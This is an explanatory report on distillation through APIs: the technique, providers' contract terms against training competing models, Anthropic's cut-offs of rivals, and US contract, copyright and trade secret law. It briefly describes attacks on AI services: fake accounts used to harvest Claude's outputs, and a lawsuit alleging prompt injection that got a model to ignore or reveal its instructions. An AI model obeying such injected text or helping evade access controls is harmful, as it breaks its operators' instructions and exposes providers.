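# API access restrictions and terms of service as defenses against distillation by rival AI developers

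## What distillation through an API is and what a provider can withhold

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The "teacher" model supplies the outputs, and the "student" model learns from them. Often the same company owns both and wants a smaller, cheaper version of its large model. In the commercial dispute of recent years, the word refers more narrowly to training a model on answers collected from a competitor's model without the competitor's permission.

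AI companies are exposed to distillation because they sell access to their models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep their strongest models on their own servers and offer them through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers. The customer never gets the model itself, but the answers can be used to train another one. Providers have responded with access restrictions: contract terms that forbid the practice, refusal of certain customers, caps on usage, monitoring, and limits on what the interface returns. Providers want to hold back followers, the developers that trail the most capable models (the frontier). People disagree widely about how many months these restrictions can delay a follower's progress.

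Suppose a follower wants its model to write better code. Its engineers gather 50,000 programming tasks, each with a set of automatic tests, and send them to a stronger model, the teacher. They run every answer against its tests and discard the failures, which leaves perhaps 40,000 exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer. The engineers then train their own model to produce the teacher's answer to each remaining task. Filtering matters because it lets the follower learn from a teacher that is often wrong without learning its mistakes.

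### From probabilities to text

In the original technique, described by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that another model gives to every class, including the wrong ones. An image classifier, for example, might give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. By learning these probabilities, the student learns which things resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

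Since the telling probabilities are often minute, the method first magnifies them. The teacher computes a raw score zᵢ for each class i and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a "temperature", normally 1. A higher T flattens the distribution, so that unlikely classes count for more in training. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained the usual way, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's softened probabilities, its errors fell to 74. In a stranger trial Hinton and his coauthors removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias value, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had picked up the shape of a 3 from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" while looking at other digits.

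At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of one) and selects one. In the coding example, the teacher might at some point give 60% to "for", 30% to "while", and split the rest among other tokens. A student with access to these probabilities trains on all of them by minimizing −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's. If only the finished program is available, and it uses "for" at that point, the student minimizes −log q("for") and gets no information about the 30% for "while".

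Researchers began distilling from text instead of probabilities because it was convenient, well before anyone sold access to chatbots. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted a machine translation student to imitate the teacher's whole sentences. The teacher's distribution over all possible sentences is far too large to handle, so they replaced it with the most probable sentence that a search could find. They then trained the student on these sentences as ordinary data. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) classes the method as data augmentation because the teacher produces more training text.

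An API usually returns only text, though OpenAI has also offered some token probabilities. Its guide *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returned probabilities for up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, and a later post on its developer forum, *Is there a way to receive the top_p probabilities?*, gives the maximum as 20. Either number is a small fraction of a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. When customers use Claude through OpenAI's software, Anthropic ignores requests for probabilities and always leaves the field for them empty, according to its documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, concludes that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through these APIs and that what people now call distillation would be better named "synthetic data".

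Providers already withhold the richest signal, yet distillation has flourished. Text also has its own advantages for a rival developer, who can check, edit and store it, and can use it even when their model splits words into different tokens from the teacher's.

### Where bought outputs enter the making of a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and a rival's outputs are more useful at some stages than at others. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Buying that much text from a competitor would be far too expensive, but some can still enter the training data through the web. The paper says that some web pages in DeepSeek's data contained many answers from OpenAI's models,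 though it also says that DeepSeek did not deliberately add any in the final phase of pretraining. A provider's access restrictions cannot stop a rival from collecting outputs that other people have already posted online.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs requests with good answers and trains the model to give those answers. The coding example belongs to this stage, as does most distilled data. A developer could buy enough data for this stage. Olmo 3, an open model, was trained on about 20 billion tokens during fine-tuning, according to Interconnects, roughly one seven-hundredth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

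In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts at a task, and training makes the good ones more likely. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek drew 16 attempts at each question. In mathematics and coding it scored them by rule (is the final answer right, does the program pass its tests), then compared each score rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

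Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and the others less probable. R1-Zero, an experimental version, went straight from pretraining to this stage, with no example answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

In reinforcement learning, the student model has to generate its own attempts. Interconnects argues that this takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, and that another model's answers can't replace those attempts. Distillation therefore helps a developer less as more of its progress comes from this stage.

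A developer can still buy tasks and grades through a rival's API. A strong model can write thousands of new problems for the student model to attempt. It can also judge answers to requests such as "make this letter friendlier", which no rule can check. DeepSeek used its own V3 as a judge while building R1. It showed V3 two candidate answers to the same question, asked for a verdict four times with the order shuffled, averaged the results, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It then used 66,000 such pairs to train a reward model, which scored R1's attempts. A developer with no good judge of its own could pay to use a rival's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes all three uses (answers, tasks and grades) in its allegations against three Chinese developers.

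A cutoff affects them differently. After its account is closed, the follower still has any example answers and tasks it saved. But a ban in the middle of a training run would interrupt live grading, unless the follower had already trained its own reward model on a batch of verdicts, as DeepSeek did with V3.

### An ordinary technique and its disputed use

In the same post that accuses its rivals, Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method and says that frontier labs routinely apply it to their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. A company that trains on the outputs of its own model doesn't violate another company's contract. DeepSeek has done this openly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how it fine-tuned a family of small models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and DeepSeek reports that these distilled models beat the small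 models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, in good part because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

Even critics of the Chinese labs accept ordinary distillation. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) says it is good for competition and criticizes only what it calls "adversarial" distillation, which violates a provider's terms. The training procedure can be identical in both cases, and a provider is unlikely to be able to tell from a single request whether the distillation is permitted.

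The dispute over whether developers may train models on a provider's outputs began in universities. In March 2023 Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned a small model that Meta had released to researchers on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the students involved, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89. The Stanford team restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade the development of competing models. Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All followed within weeks, and the idea spread that the big companies would soon have no advantage left. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) soon challenged this, finding that such models copied ChatGPT's style much better than its abilities. Most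 of that team's data came from conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so the team could imitate ChatGPT without using OpenAI's API. According to Interconnects, academics kept worrying about the terms for about a year, and the worry faded in 2024 without any provider having acted against a small model builder.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made distillation an international issue. R1 competed with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, at what DeepSeek said was a fraction of the cost. Within days, OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models" (Axios, *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence", but neither he nor OpenAI produced any. OpenAI declined to give details to Nolan (2025), who wrote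 in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that the company might find it hard to prove what had happened without seeing DeepSeek's internal data. She also pointed out that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, so DeepSeek would have had to work from the visible responses.

DeepSeek later denied the charge. Its researchers told the referees who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggested the recipe was good enough without such help. That seems a fair reading, but even if large-scale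 copying is not needed to explain R1, it could still have taken place.

### What a provider can restrict, and what decides the effect

Access restrictions act at different points in the transaction. Contract terms give customers a reason not to distill a model, but they depend on enforcement. Providers can also refuse to serve a named rival, or every company under Chinese control, before the first request, but this depends on knowing who the customer is. Usage limits and monitoring apply once requests arrive. At that stage, a request meant for distillation looks just like a legitimate one, as Jiang (2026) explains in *DistillGuard*. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across requests, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

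The remaining measures change the model's output. A provider can hide or summarize the reasoning trace, shorten or reword answers, add deliberate errors, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern that may later appear in a model trained on the output. Most of these measures risk making the product worse for everyone, and Jiang's framework scores both that damage and the protection. The provider still has to return a usable answer, since that is what customers pay for.

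How much any of this achieves comes down to how much access the restrictions really stop, what the follower can use instead, and how far its progress depended on that access to begin with. A rough formula makes the relation plain:

months withheld ≈ D × s × (1 − r)

Months withheld is the extra time by which a follower trails the frontier because of the restrictions. It equals D × s × (1 − r), where D is the delay the follower would suffer if it lost all access to rivals' outputs and found no replacement, s is the share of that access the restrictions stop, and r is the share of the loss the follower recovers from other sources. With invented values of six months for D and one half for both s and r, the result is a month and a half. The result is close to zero if D or s is close to zero, or if r is close to one.

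People who disagree about distillation often disagree about different terms of this product. Anthropic puts D high, writing that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Interconnects doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in those labs' results and thinks s will stay low, since fully restricting distillation looks almost impossible. Its answer on r is mixed and changes with time. Many models can now teach mathematics, but in early 2026 none quite matched Claude at long tasks with tools.

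The formula also treats all exchanges as equally valuable, which they are not. DeepSeek trained its small student models on about 800,000 samples. If a provider cut a follower from eight million exchanges to 800,000, it would block 90% of the traffic, but the follower might still get most of what it wanted.

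## Terms that forbid training competing models, and the rivals cut off

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Amazon all limit what customers may build with the models they sell. The limits differ, so some ways of using a rival's model break one company's contract but not another's.

OpenAI's current business terms date from January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' legal documents. The May 2025 version already had a clause on competing models, and OpenAI used the same wording in an agreement for US government buyers approved in April 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) apply to businesses that build on Claude and Gemini. xAI, which makes Grok, now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), and its *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses date from October 27. Amazon sells access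 to several companies' models, including Claude, through Bedrock. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Training Competing Models with Bedrock Outputs* quotes Amazon's clause for Bedrock as of May 2026.

| Provider | What customers may not do | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services | Classifiers and similar models that the customer keeps in-house; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its services |
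| Anthropic | Use its services to build a competing product or service, which includes training competing models; help anyone else do so | What Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google | Use its services to develop models that compete with them; extract or replicate its models | None |
| SpaceXSI | Use outputs to train any AI system, competing or not | What an order form expressly permits |
| Amazon Bedrock, as quoted by ConductAtlas | Use its services to develop foundation models or other large models that compete with any AWS service | None in the quoted sentence |

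### What the clauses cover

SpaceXSI has the strictest rule on training. A hospital that used Grok's answers to train a small program for sorting its mail would break the contract, even if it had no plans to sell a chatbot. The company's earlier rule, in an older version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, barred customers from using its services to help develop anything "similar to or competitive with" them. That rule would have allowed the hospital's program but barred a rival product that contained no trained model.

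None of the other four companies defines "compete" in its clause. OpenAI's clause covers competition with its own products and services, and Amazon's covers competition with any AWS service, so either prohibition can widen when the company launches something new. However, Amazon's clause applies only to foundation models and other large models.

Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is the fullest guide to what a provider means by competing. Anthropic lets customers use Claude's outputs to train tools for sentiment analysis, summarization, information extraction and semantic search, among others. It forbids using them to train general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. It also forbids "using Outputs as training targets for models", which appears to conflict with the tools it permits. To build a sentiment classifier, for example, a customer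 might ask Claude to label 10,000 reviews as positive or negative and then use those labels as the training targets for a small model. Anthropic presumably means targets for competing models, but in the same article it also forbids customers to train or develop AI models at all without its written permission, so a cautious company would ask first.

Anthropic says it has the rule because a model trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safety measures, and Anthropic can't monitor how others use that model. It also objects to customers using its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors.

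OpenAI's separate contract for individual ChatGPT users, the *Terms of Use* (2026), forbids them to develop competing models with its outputs, without the exception for in-house classifiers. It also forbids them to extract outputs automatically, so someone who runs a script to collect answers from a ChatGPT subscription breaks the contract whatever they do with the answers. Running a script doesn't by itself break an API customer's contract, because the API is meant to receive requests from software.

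The providers that restrict training also let customers own the outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI each assign to the customer whatever rights they have in the text, and Google promises not to claim ownership. The restriction on training is therefore a promise by the customer about how to use its own property, and it binds the customer who agreed to it.

Large customers can negotiate broader rights. Under OpenAI's terms, an order form, which a customer signs to buy the service, overrides the general agreement if the two conflict. SpaceXSI mentions permission by order form in the restriction itself. Order forms are private, so an outsider who learns that a company trained on OpenAI's outputs can't tell from the public terms whether the company broke its contract.

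### The terms of Chinese developers

DeepSeek permits distillation, which the American companies forbid. When it released R1 in January 2025, it told users they could distill the model. It also published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell them. In early 2025, the terms for its hosted service also listed distillation as a permitted use.

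In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, drafted a review of AI tools' terms to determine whether programmers could contribute AI-written code to its projects. It looked for restrictions that stay attached to a model's output and found none for DeepSeek's R1 or newer V4-Pro when people run the models themselves. Customers of DeepSeek's API also own their outputs, but they must check any output they publish and label it as AI-generated. DeepSeek had earlier released the original V3 under a licence that banned certain uses of the model and extended those bans to its output.

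Other Chinese developers mostly ask for credit or money. According to the Apache Software Foundation, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the plain MIT licence. Alibaba released a mid-sized Qwen3.8 model on similarly permissive terms, but a business that sells access to the largest Qwen3.8, or a coding assistant, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million over twelve months. Moonshot has a similar revenue condition for Kimi K3. The licence for one small Qwen coding model allows only non-commercial use and requires anyone who trains a model on its outputs and distributes that model to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen".

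Nationality doesn't fully explain the difference. OpenAI released GPT-OSS 20B, and Google released Gemma 4, as open models under licences with no special rule about outputs. Meta also gives away Llama 4's weights, but it restricts using the model's outputs to improve other models. A developer that publishes its weights can't see what people do with them on their own machines, so a ban on distillation is nearly unenforceable. It may also want others to build on its work, whereas a company that earns its money by selling access has an interest in preventing that.

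A follower barred from Claude can instead distill from a model whose terms allow it, such as GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. This raises r, the share of the loss that the follower recovers from other sources.

### Hard cases

An OpenAI customer could generate 100,000 worked solutions and post them online as a free dataset, which a rival developer could then download and train on. If the rival has no OpenAI account, it has no contract with OpenAI to breach. Even if it has an account, OpenAI defines "Output" as the response to a customer's own input and excludes responses generated for other users. On a natural reading, the rival has therefore not used "Output" under its own contract. The academics who imitated ChatGPT using conversations from ShareGPT avoided the API in this way.

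The customer who posted the dataset is in a less certain position. OpenAI requires customers to control their own end users, which doesn't cover strangers on the web. Anthropic forbids customers to "support any third party's attempt" to train a competing model. That clearly covers a contractor who collects Claude's answers for a rival, but applying it to someone who publishes a dataset for everybody is a stretch. SpaceXSI goes furthest by making customers promise not to permit any third party to train on outputs, and a public dataset with no conditions attached arguably does permit it. Google holds customers responsible for how anyone they share content with uses it. The Apache Software Foundation nevertheless found that none of the terms it reviewed for ordinary outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google restricted downstream users. Its draft lists one exception: Google bars customers from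 letting any third party train on answers that draw on its search engine.

The clauses also cover a developer that uses a rival's model only to grade its own model's attempts and never copies the rival's answers. OpenAI forbids using outputs to "develop" competing models. A verdict is an output, and "develop" is broader than "train", so the ban includes scores that decide which attempts to reward. Anthropic and Google restrict the use of their services for the same purpose, so they don't need to show that any particular text entered the training data.

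OpenAI's terms make an exception for models that "categorize, classify, or organize data", provided the customer keeps them to itself. A developer could argue that this covers a reward model like DeepSeek's, which sorts answers into better and worse and is used only in-house. It could say that it used OpenAI's outputs only to make this permitted classifier, and that the classifier, not OpenAI, then trained the chatbot. The argument seems weak, because OpenAI's outputs would still have been used, indirectly, to develop a competing model.

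The wording matters more with coding assistants. If an engineer at a rival lab asks Claude to fix a bug in the software that trains the lab's next model, no distillation takes place, because Claude's answer doesn't become training data. But the engineer has still used Claude to build a competing product, which Anthropic forbids. OpenAI's clause probably covers the same act, since the corrected code is an output that helps to develop a competing model. Anthropic's ban also covers work on a rival code editor with no new model in it, which OpenAI's clause on competing models doesn't. Fixing the lab's payroll system should be allowed under both. A provider that sees only a fragment of code often can't tell these jobs apart.

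A lab might send the same thousand dangerous requests to its own model and to a competitor's to see which refuses more of them. None of the five clauses forbids this, because comparing models is not in itself developing one, but none expressly protects it either. The same safety test can become product development if the lab uses the results. If it finds that Claude refuses requests its own model answers, and its engineers then train that model until the scores match, they have used Claude to improve a competing model.

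A customer can also become a competitor over time. A firm that sells a writing assistant might save several million of OpenAI's answers in the ordinary course of business, then decide two years later to train a general-purpose model. While its contract runs, training on those answers would be a new and forbidden use of them. After the contract ends, it is less clear whether the ban still applies, because OpenAI's May 2025 agreement listed the sections that outlast termination and omitted the one that bans competing models. The firm would still own the answers and could argue that its promise had expired. Anthropic's terms leave less room for this argument because they preserve any provision that must survive to fulfil its essential purpose.

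If OpenAI or Anthropic launches its own writing assistant, the firm starts competing with its supplier without having changed anything.

### Ending access

Providers have mostly enforced these clauses by cutting customers off, and their contracts make that easy. Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" the customer is breaking the rule on competing products. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can also end the contract for no reason on 30 days' notice. OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates its agreement, without warning if necessary. SpaceXSI normally gives a customer at least two business days to correct a material breach before suspension, though it may slow or block individual requests at once. In its agreement for government buyers, OpenAI gave up the right to suspend service merely because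 the customer has broken the contract.

Damages are a less attractive remedy, at least for Anthropic, because its terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and exclude lost profits. A follower that bought $1 million worth of outputs would owe at most $1 million under the contract, even if Anthropic lost far more business than that to the follower's new model. OpenAI protected itself better in 2025 by allowing claims for indirect losses when a customer breaches its restrictions, and by lifting the cap on damages for willful misconduct. It is unclear whether a court would enforce any of these promises.

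Three cut-offs of named companies became public between June 2025 and January 2026, all by Anthropic. The first affected Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. In early June 2025 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all the Claude 3 capacity it sold directly to the company, with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

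Neither of Kaplan's reasons concerned distillation. Windsurf's users could still use Claude with their own API keys, though this was less convenient. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, the start-up Cognition bought the company instead, and Anthropic resumed supplying Claude directly.

Anthropic then cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, Wired reported on August 1, 2025. Anthropic's spokesman said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, before the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of the terms. Wired's sources said OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API to compare it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. It said it respected the decision but found it disappointing, since its own API remained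 open to Anthropic.

Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. In practice, it distinguished between measuring a rival's model and building with it, which its contract doesn't do. Later in August, the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models.

In January 2026 the journalist Kylie Robison reported, based on a leaked memo, that xAI's staff could no longer use Claude in Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, told employees that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. He expected the change to hurt productivity but also to push xAI to develop its own coding products and models. Because xAI's engineers used Claude through Cursor, a ban on xAI's own API accounts would not have stopped them.

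A company in OpenAI's position loses little training value when a rival cuts off its access. Its own model is near the frontier, so it can learn from a rival's answers only where the rival is ahead, as Claude was widely thought to be in coding. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, six days after Wired's report, so the cut-off is very unlikely to have delayed that model.

Losing a working tool may matter more, and this is the loss Wu described. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude lets engineers write code 10% faster than the next best assistant they can use, and that coding takes up half of a six-month project. Without Claude, those three months of coding would take about nine days longer. The delay would shrink if the engineers found another way to reach Claude, or if their own company's assistant caught up. A follower with a much weaker model would also lose a model to distill from,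 but neither OpenAI nor xAI was in that position.

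## Whether courts would enforce the terms

As of early December 2026, no large AI provider appears to have sued anyone for distilling its models. Anthropic made its biggest accusation so far to US senators, not in court. It told them in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

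Lawyers therefore have to use older cases about scraped websites, song lyrics and telephone directories to predict how a court would rule. When The New York Times asked in June 2026 whether distillation is illegal, the trade secret litigator Sarah Tishler said it was not clear, according to her firm Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, make the most thorough prediction in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). They conclude that bans on competing models are less likely to survive in court than any other terms AI companies impose. They reason that because no human writes a model's answers, the provider almost certainly has no copyright in them and has to rely on contract. But a contract that forbids people to copy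 something nobody owns works like a private copyright, and some federal courts refuse to enforce such contracts. Courts that do enforce them can bind only the people who agreed to them. Judges are also wary of clauses that forbid competition.

They think some terms might still hold against a customer who really accepted them, and that a provider would have a better-tested claim against someone who got around its login system. The login claim is important because Anthropic accuses the Chinese labs of using fake accounts to get past a ban.

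### Breach of contract

To win a contract case, a provider must show that the customer agreed to the terms and broke them, and that the provider lost something as a result.

The easiest part of enforcing an API's terms is proving that the customer agreed to them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, enforces terms that users have to click to accept, but not terms merely posted on a website. In 2024 the data company Bright Data defeated Meta's contract claim because it had collected only Facebook and Instagram posts that anyone could see without logging in. An API customer can't make that argument, because the API answers only requests that include an account's key.

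Someone who registers under a false name and clicks "accept" has still agreed to the terms, and can hardly use their own lie to escape them. But the provider has to find out who accepted. If a reseller opened the account, the lab behind it can argue that only the reseller agreed to the terms. The provider would then have to prove that the reseller acted as the lab's agent, or sue the lab for inducing the reseller to break its contract. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* identifies such intermediaries as a weak point in contract claims. Anthropic says that resellers also spread their traffic across other companies' cloud platforms. It might therefore need those companies' records before it could sue.

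Henderson and Lemley think someone who collects answers on a third party's behalf probably doesn't break the terms, because providers generally let customers share outputs. But Anthropic's ban on helping others train a competing model would cover a reseller that knew what its client was doing.

Loss is harder to prove, partly because distillers usually pay for the answers they use. The provider would have to show how much business it lost to the student model, and how much of the student's success came from the bought answers instead of the distiller's own work. Anthropic's terms add another obstacle by excluding lost profits and capping each side's liability at a year's fees.

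The provider might prefer an injunction, a court order that could bar the lab from collecting more answers or selling the student model. But if the lab has already published the student's weights, thousands of people may have copies that no court order can retrieve.

### Contracts that work like copyright

Even a provider that could prove all this might lose because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and copyright law is federal. A defendant can therefore argue that a contract is unenforceable because it gives the provider rights that Congress decided not to grant.

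The Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are "equivalent" to copyright. To decide whether a state claim is equivalent, courts usually ask whether it requires something extra that makes it different in nature from a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that forbade commercial use. A customer put the listings online anyway. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the licence because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many other courts have followed that decision.

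The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached the opposite conclusion in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a website where fans transcribed song lyrics, and it accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court threw out its claim as an attempt to control copying by contract. Henderson and Lemley call this almost exactly the situation in distillation, where a provider tries to control copies of text that it doesn't own.

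Federal law can also override a contract that frustrates the purposes of copyright, even if the rights the contract creates aren't equivalent to copyright. William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, relied on this in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had copied public posts from X and sold them, and X sued for breach of its terms. Alsup ruled that X had only a licence to its users' posts and couldn't use a contract to exclude everyone else from them. He added that enforcement would remove the public's right to fair use, which is copying the law allows without permission, and would restrict material that Congress had left free. Henderson and Lemley argue that all of this reasoning applies to AI providers, which assign the rights in outputs to customers and defend their own training on other people's work as fair use.

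The comparison is limited because Alsup was dealing with terms that X had imposed on hundreds of millions of users, and he said he was not concerned with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. A large AI lab that signs an order form with OpenAI looks much more like a party to that second kind of contract. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* describes a dispute over one. Fastcase, which had licensed legal data to Alexi, ended the licence and sued, saying that Alexi had used the data for a generative AI product that the licence didn't allow. Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to prevent this. A lab that only clicked through standard terms falls somewhere between Alexi and an ordinary user of X.

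Anthropic has itself argued for preemption as a defendant. Reddit sued it in California state court in June 2025 for scraping posts to train Claude, and pleaded breach of contract instead of copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*. Anthropic could cite this ruling to support its own contract claims if it ever sued a distiller in California.

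Thompson's ruling probably doesn't settle the matter. A defendant generally can't move a case to federal court just because it has a federal defence, and Alsup's reasoning provides such a defence. Anthropic can presumably raise that defence again in state court. Neither judge's decision binds other judges, so a provider that sued in San Francisco could not be sure which view its judge would take.

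Winning might also hurt AI providers, because if courts enforce their "do not train" clauses, websites can use the same rulings against them. Henderson and Lemley suggest that this is one reason nobody has sued. The companies would also make awkward plaintiffs. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books and that music publishers are suing it for another $3 billion, while OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York.

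### Copyright in the answers

A copyright claim would be more powerful than a contract claim because it would also apply to people who never had an account. But the provider would have to own a valid copyright and show that the lab copied protected expression.

US copyright requires a human author, as a federal court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023). The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. A user can ask for a poem about copyright in the style of Shakespeare, but the machine determines the rhymes and the words. A provider could argue that its staff are the authors because they chose the training data and taught the model how to write. Henderson and Lemley think this control is too remote from any particular answer. The provider has also assigned any rights it holds in the output to the customer, here the distiller or its reseller.

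A lab that saves a million answers as a dataset copies them word for word. But the student model learns mainly how to do things, such as find a bug in a program, and copyright doesn't cover methods. Monash Lens compares this to *Lotus v. Borland*, in which an appeals court let Borland copy the menu commands of a rival's spreadsheet because they were a method of operation. Copyright also doesn't protect effort for its own sake, so the billions spent on training the teacher model wouldn't strengthen its developer's claim.

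Some companies want the law changed. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* reports that the Copyright Office rejected the argument that foreign distillation of American models called for new protection.

A provider could patent a method of training or running a model, but it would have to publish the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. To enforce the patent, it would also have to show that the lab used the method. Distillation doesn't require this, because a student model can learn from the teacher's answers even if the two models have completely different internal designs.

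### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A rival breaks the law if it gets the information by improper means. Model weights easily qualify as secrets, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, but distillation uses only answers that the provider sells to the public. US law also expressly allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to find out how it works.

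Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* replies that the reverse engineering defense protects someone who owns a product outright, whereas an API customer has only conditional permission to use outputs. On this view, a lab that accepts the conditions and then breaks them loses the protection. The article adds that the federal statute already treats electronic spying and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper.

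The argument about secrecy seems weak. A customer who promises not to train a rival model hasn't promised to keep the answers secret, and providers generally let customers publish them. Fake accounts are more of a problem for the distilling lab because the statute also lists misrepresentation as improper means, but improper means matter only if there is a trade secret.

A provider could argue that its model's answers are a trade secret as a collection, even though no single answer is secret. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) offers some support for this. In that case, a competitor used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, ruled that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up one quote at a time. The comparison isn't exact, because those quotes came from an existing database, while a model writes its answers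 on request.

The claim would be stronger if a lab used deceptive prompts to extract text that the provider takes steps to conceal and doesn't sell to anyone, such as a model's full reasoning trace.

A dispute between two medical AI companies came close to testing whether courts would enforce these terms. OpenEvidence sued Pathway on February 26, 2025, and Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) expected the case to help decide whether extracting information from a rival's model is lawful reverse engineering. OpenEvidence complained of prompt injection, or writing inputs that get a model to ignore its instructions or reveal them. It later dropped its trade secret and copyright claims, so the court never decided whether prompt injection is an improper means of acquiring trade secrets. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* reports that OpenEvidence's contract claims survived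 a motion to dismiss. This means only that the claims could succeed if OpenEvidence proves the facts it alleged, but it is a better result than Henderson and Lemley's argument would suggest.

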